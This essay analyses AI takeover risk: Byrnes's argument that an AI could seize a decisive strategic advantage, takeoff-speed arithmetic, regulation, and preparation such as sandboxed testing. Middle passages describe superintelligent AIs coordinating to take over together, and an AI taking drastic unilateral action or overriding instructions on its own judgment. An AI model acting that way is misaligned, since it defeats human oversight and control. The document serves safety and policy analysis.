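Byrnes thinks it will be very hard to keep any AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* uses the idea of "free energy", a term he credits to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano, which means opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or blocked. Examples are businesses nobody has started, chips nobody has hacked or secured, and people nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. A superintelligence may find a great deal of free energy in a situation where a person would find none.

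Christiano suggested that trustworthy AIs could take the opportunities a hostile AI might exploit, leaving little for it. Byrnes replies that if AI goes from nearly useless to superintelligent in two years or less, too many opportunities will appear at once. He doesn't think a few intermediate stages would help. If mediocre AIs ran on chips everywhere for five years, they would take the opportunities they could see, but the first superintelligence would see many others. Three or five steps wouldn't be enough either, he says, because at least one would be so large that the first AI to take it could overwhelm everyone else.

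The size of the steps matters more than Byrnes allows. Suppose AI becomes a million times as productive between human level and superintelligence. Three equal steps would each multiply its productivity by 100, five by about 16, and twenty by about 2. An actor with 1% of the world's AI capacity would have about half of the total after taking a 100-fold step alone, but only 14% after a 16-fold step. Byrnes could answer that AI capacity can't be summed this way, since an ASI might invent things that no number of weaker AIs could.

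Rivals also keep improving. The next table compares the leader with a rival who follows the same path some time later, assuming the same millionfold climb at a steady exponential rate.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | With a 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 2 years | 6 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 16 times |
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 4 times |

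Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. On these figures, Byrnes's conclusion is convincing for a six-month takeoff but much less so for a ten-year one with rivals close behind. He thinks leads tend to grow, since an AI that steals some chips can use them to steal more. Hanson observes that other places copied Edinburgh's industry, which suggests that leads can also shrink.

AI's motives would still matter in a slower takeoff. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith expects people to rely increasingly on superintelligent AIs to guard against other superintelligent AIs. If the two groups coordinated, they could take over together. Simpler tools, strong defences and limits on secret communication might delay this vulnerability, but he thinks it will be hard to avoid in the end. So Byrnes is probably right that people will eventually depend on AI's motives, even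 if he is wrong that one AI will be able to dominate all the others.

Byrnes thinks such an advantage is definitely bad, but accepts that every alternative might be worse. He finds only two versions of Carlsmith's plan plausible. In one, an AI takes some drastic step to protect the world, such as securing or destroying the chips in every data centre, and might then delete itself. In the other, very powerful AIs with good motives do what they think is best instead of simply following instructions. Carlsmith thinks searching for one drastic act can mislead people, because many small improvements by many actors could achieve as much. But a short gap might not leave enough time for those improvements.

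### Whom the rules of 2026 would reach

Byrnes expects that once people know how the new method works, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train ASI. He therefore thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running.

Current laws apply mainly to large developers. California's SB 53 covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Byrnes estimates that training brain-like AGI would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold. Greenblatt's inefficient early version would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law would cover it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

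The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has an even narrower reach. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the accord still covers only the six companies that signed it.

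Proposals to pace the frontier of AI also focus on the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in, and OpenAI promised to do the same. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories have also asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to notice a new method developed there, but they would miss one developed in a university laboratory.

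In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about limits on computing power. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He considers a delay worthwhile if each year lowers the risk of losing control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks would be easy at first. If Byrnes is right, though, a delay before the new method appears lowers the risk only if people use the time to prepare for that method.

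Better algorithms would gradually weaken such limits. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an illicit project with a fraction s of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader after

T = 8 months × log₂(1/s)

That is a little over two years for a project with 10% of the leader's computing power, and about four and a half for one with 1%. Either could take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from changes that mainly help large training runs. Carlsmith warns that restrictions on algorithms are much harder to verify than restrictions on chips, and that the surveillance needed to enforce them worldwide would itself be frightening. His estimate of a few years is based on the huge amounts of computing power that present methods need. Small groups using Byrnes's method would be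 below almost any practical limit on computing power from the start.

The number of actors also affects whether restraint can last. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries racing to build ASI. Each faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds ASI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Each then has good reason to go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, both do so 81% of the time. With 20,000 actors who each have a 99.99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 14%.

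Byrnes thinks it would be nearly impossible to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs may encourage researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful. These researchers can say that they dislike LLMs too, and many already describe their work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" and "controllability".

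### What to prepare now

Better computer security and better defences against engineered diseases make sense whether the gap is short or long. If the gap is long, they make it harder for AI to take over and so extend Carlsmith's sweet spot. If it is short, they remove some of the free energy before ASI arrives. Much of this work can start with today's LLMs.

Research on the motives of AIs that keep learning is also useful in both cases. Byrnes thinks it can start now, because researchers can already study the brain, and he wants most of it finished before the method looks relevant. LLM developers will need some of the same answers if their models start to retain what they learn from experience.

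Governments can also make cooperation easier. Byrnes would like them to announce that AI companies can work together on safety without breaking competition law. MacAskill recommends designing new institutions in advance, and building and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early enough that they are in wide use before an intelligence explosion starts. Inspections of data centres are also worth developing, because nobody knows how much computing power the first human-level AI will need. They would be most useful if the gap is long or if that AI needs a lot of computing power.

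Byrnes wants researchers to work out in advance how to test a new kind of AI in a sealed computer environment. This is the main precaution for a short gap, and it is also inexpensive. Laboratories and universities could add a rule about whom to tell, in confidence, when a small program unexpectedly starts to learn the way a person does. The people who get that result may have only weeks to act on it, and they probably won't work for a company covered by any of the 2026 agreements.
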